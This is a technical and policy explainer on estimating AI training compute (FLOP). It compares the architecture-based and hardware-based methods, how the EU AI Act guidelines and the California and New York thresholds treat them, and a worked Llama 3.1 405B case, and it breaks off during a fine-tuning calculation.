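# How far apart the lowest and highest defensible training-compute estimates are for published AI models

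## Training compute and the two ways to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them. Laws in the European Union and California use this total to decide which developers take on extra duties, so how a developer estimates it can affect whether those duties apply. The two standard methods are to estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and how long they ran.

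A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. During a training run, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. A large run does this for trillions of tokens on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Developers usually report the hardware time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so 1,000 GPUs running for 10 hours use 10,000 GPU-hours.

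### Why laws count operations

The case for regulating AI models by training compute rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to build it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add the practical reasons that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders can check it to some degree without seeing the model's design.

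They also concede that the link is loosening. Further training after the main run can sharpen particular skills for very little compute, and some models now do much of their work while answering a question, which no count of training operations captures. Compute was never a reliable guide to how a model does on one particular task anyway. Lawmakers have settled for a rough sign of capability, with lines at three levels:

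- 10^23 FLOP: above this, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model that generates language, images or video as "general-purpose", with exceptions.
- 10^25 FLOP: above this, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones, which brings the duties for "systemic risk".
- 10^26 FLOP: above this, California's SB 53 classes a model as a "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

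### Counting the model's operations

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying tables of parameters (matrices) by lists of numbers that represent the text. A table with m rows and k columns has m × k parameters. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by one input number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 × m × k FLOP. Across all the tables, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

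The backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it has two jobs at every table. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter, which the update requires. It also calculates how the error depends on each input to the table, because the layer before needs that for its own calculation. Each job is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one and costs another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-generating model, sets out the same derivation. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

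- forward pass: 2 × N × D
- backward pass: 4 × N × D
- training compute: C ≈ 6 × N × D

This is the architecture-based estimate. Kaplan and colleagues used 6N FLOP per token in 2020, and so did OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of models that run some of their layers repeatedly, still calls the 2-plus-4 split the "usual convention". A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, since 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13.

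The "≈" reflects several small decisions about what to count. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves their totals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for the research group's database of notable models, counts two, as chip makers usually do when stating speed. Authors also differ on which parameters to include in N. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the table that converts each token into a list of numbers because it needs only a lookup, no arithmetic, although a model's advertised size normally includes it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes that input table but includes the corresponding output table, which does require multiplication.

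Attention, the step that relates each token to the tokens before it, adds operations whose number grows with the length of the text. These operations made up about 2% of the total in the Beam run and typically make up less than 10% in the models that the GPT-3 paper compares.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for one token. The total number of parameters can be more than ten times larger.

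### Counting the hardware's operations

The hardware-based estimate requires no knowledge of the model. A chip that can perform H operations per second performs at most L × H of them in L seconds, and N chips perform at most N × L × H. Real chips never keep up that pace for a whole run. A last factor, the utilisation U, gives the fraction they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Both formulas conventionally use the letter N, which here means the number of chips, not parameters. N × L is the GPU-hours converted to seconds.

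H is the chip's theoretical peak speed, which estimators take from the manufacturer's data sheet. It is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the number of operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's H100 with 16-bit numbers. An H100 running at that speed for an hour would perform 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 ≈ 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP.

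A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply, and going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the peak speed. An 8-bit multiplication still counts as one operation, so the estimator needs the peak speed for the format the run used. This is a source of disagreement about the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Data sheets can also list a higher speed for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips zeros. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that this figure applies only to running a finished model.

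Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language-model training at 20% to 60% of peak, so the figure chosen can change an estimate threefold. Even well-resourced operators sometimes run near the bottom of that range. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, regard 35–50% as healthy, but training on a group of the company's own large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks.

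### What utilisation measures

The figure that belongs in the formula is usually model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, define it for one chip; for a whole cluster it becomes

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak speed)

The developer calculates the number of operations per second rather than measuring it directly. They measure how many tokens the system processes per second, then multiply by the operations per token implied by the model's design, often the same 6N as before.

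Monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all, so a chip stalled on its memory still counts as busy. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 short training tests on six kinds of GPU. When they fed the chips one text at a time, the NVIDIA GPUs reported 40–55% utilisation while MFU was around 1%. An AMD chip reported 100% at every load. With 128 texts at a time, the NVIDIA GPUs reported near 90% utilisation while MFU was between 28% and 44%. Even in those favourable conditions, using reported utilisation in the formula instead of MFU would overestimate training compute by a factor of two or three.

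Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is similar to MFU but also counts repeated work. Developers often save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes this repetition, with the equivalent of four forward passes per layer where the standard formula has three. The explainer *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* puts the difference between HFU and MFU at about 33%, so the same run could have an MFU of 39% and an HFU of 52%.

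### Why the two methods agree by construction

Suppose a run lasts L seconds and gets through D tokens, so that it processes D / L tokens per second. Putting the definition of MFU into the hardware formula gives

N × L × H × MFU = N × L × H × (D / L × operations per token) / (N × H) = D × operations per token

The chips, the hours and the peak speed all cancel, leaving the architecture-based estimate, which is exactly 6 × parameters × tokens if the developer took 6 operations per parameter per token. So if a developer measured MFU over all the hours it counts, the two methods must agree, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Even a wrong peak speed doesn't change the result, as long as the MFU calculation and the hardware-based estimate use the same figure.

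Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose reported MFU of 54.27% made it look like one of the best performers in NVIDIA's fleet. Counters built into the chips, which record the work the hardware does, measured utilisation at 25.58%. The reported figure was too high because the training software used an operation count that did not fit the model's architecture. A hardware-based estimate using the reported MFU would have been more than double the compute the chips actually performed, and it would have matched an architecture-based estimate that used the same faulty count.

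This somewhat weakens a proposal by Erben and colleagues, who want regulators to require both estimates and treat a large divergence as a warning sign. Comparing the estimates works as a check only if the utilisation figure comes from a source other than the operation count, such as the counters in the chips.

### Where disagreement comes from

When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by up to a factor of 1.7. The most common reason for such gaps is probably an assumed utilisation. If a developer hasn't published a measured figure, the estimator uses a standard value, and any error in it directly affects the result. For OpenAI's Image GPT, Epoch AI had only a statement that training took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. Assuming 30% utilisation, it estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP; 50% would have given 1.35 × 10^22. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count the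 model's operations. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, covers any training technique and reveals less about the model. Both positions are reasonable, but the hardware method depends heavily on developers disclosing a utilisation they measured.

An estimate based on GPU-hours can also be too high if it applies the utilization from steady operation to all the hours. The Beam run reached an MFU of 21% in steady operation, but slow restarts after interruptions lowered the average over all executed training steps to 18%. Using 21% for all the hours would overstate the compute by about 17%. The overstatement would be larger if the developer's GPU-hours include time in which the chips executed no steps.

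The remaining possibility is that the two estimates count different operations, since one may include attention or recomputed work and the other may not. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU for GPU runs from active parameters but uses total parameters when the active number is unavailable. For a mixture-of-experts model, that substitution would inflate MFU severalfold, along with any hardware-based estimate that uses it.

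A hypothetical model shows the size of these effects. It has 10 billion parameters, all active, and trains on 1.8 trillion tokens. The developer uses 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 75 productive hours at 40% MFU, and pays for another 25 hours when the cluster is restarting or idle.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 6 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.08 × 10^23 |
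| Productive hours, measured 40% | 75,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 | 1.08 × 10^23 |
| Productive hours, assumed 30% | 75,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.30 | 0.81 × 10^23 |
| Productive hours, assumed 50% | 75,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.50 | 1.35 × 10^23 |
| All paid hours, 40% | 100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 | 1.44 × 10^23 |
| Architecture-based, with full recomputation | 8 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.44 × 10^23 |

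The highest result is about 1.8 times the lowest, and only the lowest is below the 10^23 threshold. The row for all paid hours is too high because it applies 40% MFU to 25 hours when the cluster wasn't training. Average MFU over the full 100 hours is 30%, which brings the result back to 100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.30 = 1.08 × 10^23.

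## What the rules let a developer choose

In the EU, a developer may estimate training compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), C(2025) 5045, sets this rule. Paragraphs 117 to 133 cover the choice of method, the operations to include and the permitted error. California and New York, whose thresholds are ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, set no rules for the method.

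The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models have probably not changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026 as dates for such guidelines. The July date looks like a slip, since the Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July 2025 and they already contain the 10^23 threshold that Mayer Brown describes. The April date is harder to explain, but in May 2026 the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 text. Developers also have no technical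 standard to follow, since the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

Small differences between estimates matter more when many models are near a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

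### Choosing a method

The Commission describes the hardware-based and architecture-based methods but doesn't require developers to use either one or to compare the two. A developer may use whichever is "appropriate to what is being estimated". This seems to allow a mixture, such as counting the model's operations for the main run and GPU time for later fine-tuning.

Whatever the method, every operation counts equally at every number format, so a developer gets no discount for training with 8-bit numbers.

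The general rule for the architecture-based method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. The Commission offers 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation for "some dense" large language models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. It defines the parameter count as the total, which in a dense model equals the active count. A developer that used this formula with the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model would be applying it outside its stated range.

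The Commission's footnote on when the approximation works appears to contain a mistake. The formula leaves out attention, so it is accurate only if attention is a small part of the computation. The Commission requires the number of parameters to be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets this condition, since one billion parameters would be enough for an input of nearly 12 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites for the formula, instead compared one-twelfth of the input length with the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

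A count of the operations shows why width is the right comparison. In a standard design with n layers and width d, the layers hold about 12 × n × d² parameters and therefore need 24 × n × d² FLOP per token in the forward pass. With an input of s tokens, attention adds about 2 × n × s × d. So

attention / everything else = (2 × n × s × d) / (24 × n × d²) = s / (12 × d)

With inputs of 8,000 tokens, attention adds about 4% to the training compute of a large model with a width of 16,000, and 33% to that of a small model with a width of 2,000. If the small model's developer relied on the footnote and left attention out, the true total would be 1.33 times its estimate, which is already outside the 30% margin.

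For the hardware-based method, the Commission asks for the number of chips, the time in use, the peak speed and the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". It does not define utilisation, so the phrase could mean MFU, HFU or the share of time a chip was busy.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the best utilization measure for this estimate. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) includes recomputed work, which the Commission lets developers leave out, and using the share of time the chips are busy would overstate the compute. The Commission also wants utilization averaged over "the duration of use", so a developer that counts idle hours in the duration has to include them in the average too.

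### What counts as training

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which determines whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they need the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of parameter updates stays below the lower threshold even if its developer used another 3 × 10^22 FLOP to generate training text.

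The annex gives examples of what goes into the cumulative total and what need not:

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates parameters | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Training the parent model in distillation |
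| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score outputs |
| | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| | Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. Producing it takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but a developer may discard most of the output. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train another model of the same size:

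- generating the data: 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- training on the selected data: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 2.6 × 10^24, and more than three-quarters of it comes from generation. A developer that counted generation only for the tokens it kept would report 8 × 10^23, less than a third of the correct figure.

If the developer published all 10 trillion tokens, the wording would apparently let it leave out all the compute used to generate them. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but not for data the developer generated itself, since it knows where that data came from.

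The rules are also unclear about some discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, but none counts if an experiment fails and the developer discards all its output. If a developer tries ten ways of generating data and uses the output of one, the Commission doesn't explain whether the other nine are discarded samples or failed experiments.

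Distillation means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a budget of 2 × 10^24 more. If it continues training that model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold. If it instead trains a new model to imitate the old one, the parent's 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't count. The compute used to generate any private training text with the parent still counts, but the total could be far below 10^25, even though much of the new model's ability comes from the parent.

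Training after release probably also counts. The Commission treats later development by the same developer as part of the same model, and tells developers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle. But a recital to the AI Act describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment". A developer whose model passed the compute threshold through an update could cite that phrase to argue that the update doesn't count, although the recital introduces its examples with "includes" and so doesn't clearly exclude later training.

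### Where the Joint Research Centre study differs

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) as outside experts, so it is advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, and allowing exclusions under clear criteria. This rule is close to the Commission's definition for the 10^23 threshold, but they propose applying it to the cumulative total.

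Taken by itself, this default covers less synthetic data than the Commission's rule. Generating training text doesn't update any parameters, so the 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would count only under a separate rule. The default is also hard to apply to merged models, because averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute and the parameter updates took place in the parent models, which the developer may never have deployed. Erben and colleagues say that merging and distillation need their own guidance, and they ask for more clarity about what "cumulative" means. The Commission counts the parent models' compute for merging but not for distillation.

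### The 30% margin

The Commission sets the margin at 30% "of the reported estimate", not of the true value. If R is the reported figure and T is the true one, then

0.7 × R ≤ T ≤ 1.3 × R

Solving for R gives

T / 1.3 ≤ R ≤ T / 0.7, or about 0.77 × T ≤ R ≤ 1.43 × T

A developer can therefore overstate its compute by 43% but understate it by only 23%.

The margin also gives a test for two competing estimates of the same run. If both are within the margin, the true value is at most 1.3 times the lower one and at least 0.7 times the higher one. That is possible only if

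higher estimate / lower estimate ≤ 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

If the spread exceeds 1.86, at least one of the estimates fails the condition, whatever the true value is. The same limit would apply if the Commission had meant 30% of the true value, because R would then lie between 0.7 × T and 1.3 × T.

Even when the spread is below 1.86, an estimate can fall outside the margin. In the hypothetical run in the previous section, the estimates ranged from 0.81 × 10^23 to 1.44 × 10^23, a spread of 1.78. Both could be within the margin only if the true value were between 1.01 × 10^23 and 1.05 × 10^23. The true value was 1.08 × 10^23, so the lowest estimate is outside the margin.

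The error margin allows some differences in what developers count. A developer may leave out recomputed work, but the Commission doesn't forbid including it. Including a full repeat of the forward pass makes the estimate 1.33 times the true value. That is within the margin, but the margin covers the overall error, so any further overstatement has to stay below about 7%.

Under the guidelines, a reported value at or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold can be accurate enough even if the true value is as high as 1.3 × 10^25. This tolerance doesn't change the legal threshold, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above it even if an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 is acceptable.

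According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Both figures are estimates, and if one is too high and the other too low, a true ratio of one-third could be estimated at anywhere between 0.18 and 0.62. Using the same method for both would reduce this error, but the Commission doesn't require it.

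### "Best judgement"

The estimate must be within the margin in the provider's "best judgement", which protects a developer that makes an honest mistake. It is less clear whether this also protects a developer that knows the right estimate and reports a more convenient one.

Suppose a developer's logs show an average MFU of 38% and a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer ignores the logs, assumes an MFU of 30%, and gets 1.2 × 10^25 × 30 / 38 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true value is 1.27 times this estimate, so the developer can truthfully say that the estimate is within 30%. On a literal reading, the developer has complied, because the Commission asks for a sufficiently accurate estimate and the annex does not require the most accurate one available.

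The case against that reading is stronger. The Commission says the margin exists because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training is complete, and this developer has no such difficulty. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties, which would be hard to do honestly here without mentioning the logs. Most importantly, the duty to notify the Commission arises when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. A developer that knows its model has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP still knows the threshold has been met, even if a less accurate calculation gives a figure below it.

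The protection is strongest at the planning stage, when an assumed utilisation may be the best figure available. The Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before the main run starts and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold. If it falls below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring actual and expected compute. Once the run is over, the developer normally has logs, which make an assumed utilisation much harder to justify.

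A notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer reached it, including any approximations it made for lack of precise information. The description is probably more useful than the number, because two significant figures suggest far more precision than a 30% margin provides.

### Stock utilisation values

The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples and gives no reason for it. In 2022, Epoch AI advised assuming 30% for language models and 40% for other models, and both figures fall within the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give.

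The annex works through eight unnamed models to illustrate the formulas and justify the 10^23 threshold. It uses parameters and tokens for six of them and GPU-hours for two: an image generator called Model B, and Model H, whose published details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Model B took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, which the Commission credits with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed they would have performed

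200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10^12 = 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP

The table applies each stock value to that total. The middle column gives the range of true utilisation for which the estimate is within 30%, if all the other inputs are exact.

| Assumed utilisation | True utilisation must be | Model B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14–26% | 0.43 × 10^23 |
| 30% | 21–39% | 0.65 × 10^23 |
| 40% | 28–52% | 0.86 × 10^23 |
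| 50% | 35–65% | 1.08 × 10^23 |
| 60% | 42–78% | 1.30 × 10^23 |

Model B exceeds the 10^23 threshold only if its utilisation was above about 46%. The Commission uses Model B as one of its examples to justify the threshold, but doesn't explain why it assumes utilisation was that high.

Assuming 50% utilisation instead of 30% raises a compute estimate by a factor of 1.67, which is within the 1.86 limit. Both assumptions are acceptable for the same run only if its true utilisation was between 35% and 39%. For a run at 20% utilisation, the average on NVIDIA's clusters, the Commission's 50% would overstate training compute by a factor of 2.5.

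### The 10^26 thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a loophole, because chips can also do the arithmetic with whole numbers. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A company also counts as a frontier developer if it has started training a model and intends to use that much compute.

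New York's RAISE Act has a 10^26 threshold too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above that threshold if their compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, whereas the EU guidelines let developers leave the parent model's training compute out of the count. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

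Neither state prescribes an estimation method or allows a margin like the EU's 30%. If a model used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, a report of 9.9 × 10^25 would be only 6% too low but would wrongly place the model below the threshold. The 1.86 test can show that two estimates for such a model conflict, but it has no legal force in either state.

### Measured, assumed and wrong estimates

An estimate is defensible if someone who knows everything the estimator knows could honestly believe it is within 30% of the true value and could document each step. So the same figure can be defensible for an outside researcher and indefensible for the developer. For example, a researcher who has only GPU-hours may reasonably assume 40% utilisation, but the developer may not if its logs show 25%.

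Estimates from measured data use figures that the developer recorded for the run, such as parameters and tokens, or GPU-hours and the average MFU over those hours. They normally take precedence but can still be wrong, as with the NVIDIA job whose reported MFU was twice what the chips' counters recorded. Estimates from assumed values fill at least one gap with a stock figure, and are defensible only while nobody has a better one. An estimate is plainly wrong if it contradicts a known fact about the run or a rule about what to count, for example by using the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, using the peak speed for sparse arithmetic, or counting the compute for only the synthetic samples the developer kept.

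Applied to the hypothetical run, with its true value of 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, the categories look like this:

| Estimate | Kind | Result (FLOP) | True value / estimate | Within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | Measured | 1.08 × 10^23 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Productive hours at 40% | Measured | 1.08 × 10^23 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Including full recomputation | Measured | 1.44 × 10^23 | 0.75 | Yes |
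| Productive hours at 50% | Assumed | 1.35 × 10^23 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Productive hours at 30% | Assumed | 0.81 × 10^23 | 1.33 | No |
| All paid hours at 40% | Wrong | 1.44 × 10^23 | 0.75 | Yes |

The estimate in the last row is within the margin only because there were just 25 idle hours. With 50, the same mistake would give an estimate of 125,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the true value would be only 0.6 times that.

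## Llama 3.1 405B: a narrow spread far from any threshold

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest of three language models Meta released in July 2024. Meta published the inputs for both estimation methods and the utilisation it measured during the run, which few developers do. The estimates below range from 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so all are well above the EU's 10^25 threshold and well below the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York.

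### What Meta disclosed

The GPU-hours come from Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes. The other figures come from the paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team.

- Parameters: 405 billion, all of them active
- Training tokens: 15.6 trillion
- Chips: up to 16,384 H100s
- GPU time: 30.84 million GPU-hours
- MFU: 38% to 43%, with 16-bit numbers
- Meta's own total for pre-training: 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

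If Meta had used all 16,384 chips throughout, the GPU-hours would amount to about 78 days. The MFU range covers three set-ups:

| Chips | Input length (tokens) | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Dividing each speed by its MFU gives a peak between 976 and 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, which fits the H100's 989 trillion after rounding. The speeds cover only the time when training was running, so time lost to restarts would lower any average over the whole period. Meta doesn't give the hours spent in each set-up, so outsiders can't calculate a weighted average.

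### The estimates

At peak speed, the chips would have performed

30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.098 × 10^26 FLOP

Each hardware-based estimate is that total multiplied by a utilisation figure. The table also includes two more detailed operation counts, one by Erben and colleagues and one that uses the figure of 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token input that NVIDIA publishes with a speed test for this model.

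| Estimate | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues, with attention | detailed count | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's count, with attention | 2.17 × 10^16 / 8,192 × 15.6 × 10^12 | 4.13 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at the lowest measured MFU, 38% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.38 | 4.17 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at the highest measured MFU, 43% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.43 | 4.72 × 10^25 |
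| GPU-hours at an assumed 30% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.30 | 3.29 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at an assumed 50% | 1.098 × 10^26 × 0.50 | 5.49 × 10^25 |

The 43% row is best read as an upper bound. None of the three set-ups exceeded 43%, so the average over all the hours must have been lower.

Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP matches the first row after rounding, so it is probably the same calculation rather than a separate measurement. Meta also used small test runs to work out the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP for that combination, 5% over the budget, so Meta either counted slightly differently or rounded along the way.

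The model card gives the training data only as about 15 trillion tokens. An estimate based on that number would be 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% lower than one based on the paper's token count.

### How much attention adds

Attention accounts for most of the difference between the first three rows. In training, it adds about 6 × layers × input length × width FLOP per token, which is three times the forward-pass figure in the previous section. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The rest of the model takes 6 × 405 × 10^9 = 2.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

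| Input length (tokens) | Attention, FLOP per token | Added to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.01 × 10^11 | 4% |
| 131,072 | 1.62 × 10^12 | 67% |

Meta trained on short inputs for most of the run and used long ones for only about 800 billion tokens near the end, roughly 5% of the total. If all of those inputs had the full length, attention took

- short inputs: 14.8 × 10^12 × 1.01 × 10^11 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP
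- long inputs: 0.8 × 10^12 × 1.62 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The last 5% of the tokens therefore needed almost as much attention compute as the other 95%. Adding the attention compute for both groups to the simple formula's 3.79 × 10^25 gives 4.07 × 10^25. Leaving out the input table, which needs no arithmetic, lowers the total to 4.06 × 10^25, the same as Erben and colleagues found. They describe the difference from the simple formula as about 6%, which is its share of the larger figure. It is 7% of the simple formula's result.

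Even 7% is probably a little high. Meta lengthened the inputs in six stages, so not all 800 billion tokens were in inputs of 131,072 tokens. It also blocked attention between unrelated documents that shared an input, which reduces the arithmetic the model strictly needs.

NVIDIA's count is close to 4.06 × 10^25 partly by coincidence. NVIDIA counts attention as if the model related every token to the whole input, including later text. A language model doesn't use later text when it predicts the next token, so this doubles the computation counted for attention. NVIDIA also assumes 16 key-value heads, a component of the attention layers, where *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 8. That adds another 1%. Correcting both would lower the result to 3.94 × 10^25, but that figure still assumes short inputs for the whole run. Keeping NVIDIA's way of counting attention, but with 8 key-value heads and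 the long inputs included, would give about 4.3 × 10^25.

Recomputation can add a third to an estimate, but it makes little difference here. Meta fitted training on 8,192-token inputs into memory without recomputing anything. If Meta repeated the whole forward pass for the longer inputs, including attention, that would have added about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of the total.

### Why the hours and the tokens don't quite match

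The two methods would agree exactly if average utilisation over all 30.84 million GPU-hours had been

3.79 × 10^25 / 1.098 × 10^26 ≈ 34.5%

This is below the lowest MFU that Meta reports. At 41%, the chips would have needed 26.0 million GPU-hours to perform 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves 4.9 million hours, or 16% of the total, unexplained.

Part of this gap probably comes from comparing different operation counts. Meta doesn't say which operations its MFU includes, but they probably include attention. If they didn't, the 380 trillion FLOP/s reported for long inputs would cover only part of the work, and the chips would have been running at up to 380 × 1.67 ≈ 634 trillion FLOP/s. That would be 64% of peak, which is unlikely in the set-up where Meta reports its lowest utilisation. With attention included, the total to compare is about 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies average utilisation of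 37.0%. At 41% utilisation while running, 3.0 million GPU-hours, or about 10%, remain unexplained.

Restarts and idle time could explain that gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, about one every three hours, and a single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the share was exactly 90%, average utilisation would have been 0.90 × 41% = 36.9%, almost the same as the 37.0% above.

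But 90% is only a lower limit. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced MFU by only about 1%. If useful training took up 97% of the time, for instance, around 2 million GPU-hours would still be unexplained.

Fine-tuning is the obvious candidate. Meta describes the GPU-hours as the "total GPU time required for training each model" but doesn't break them down by stage, so they may or may not include the fine-tuning done after pre-training. This consisted of six rounds of training on example answers and on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

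The compute for this was small. Training on example answers took up to 9,000 steps. Suppose Meta took that many in every round and used as many tokens per step as in pre-training, about 16 million:

- tokens: 6 × 9,000 × 16 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^11
- compute: 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 8.6 × 10^11 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

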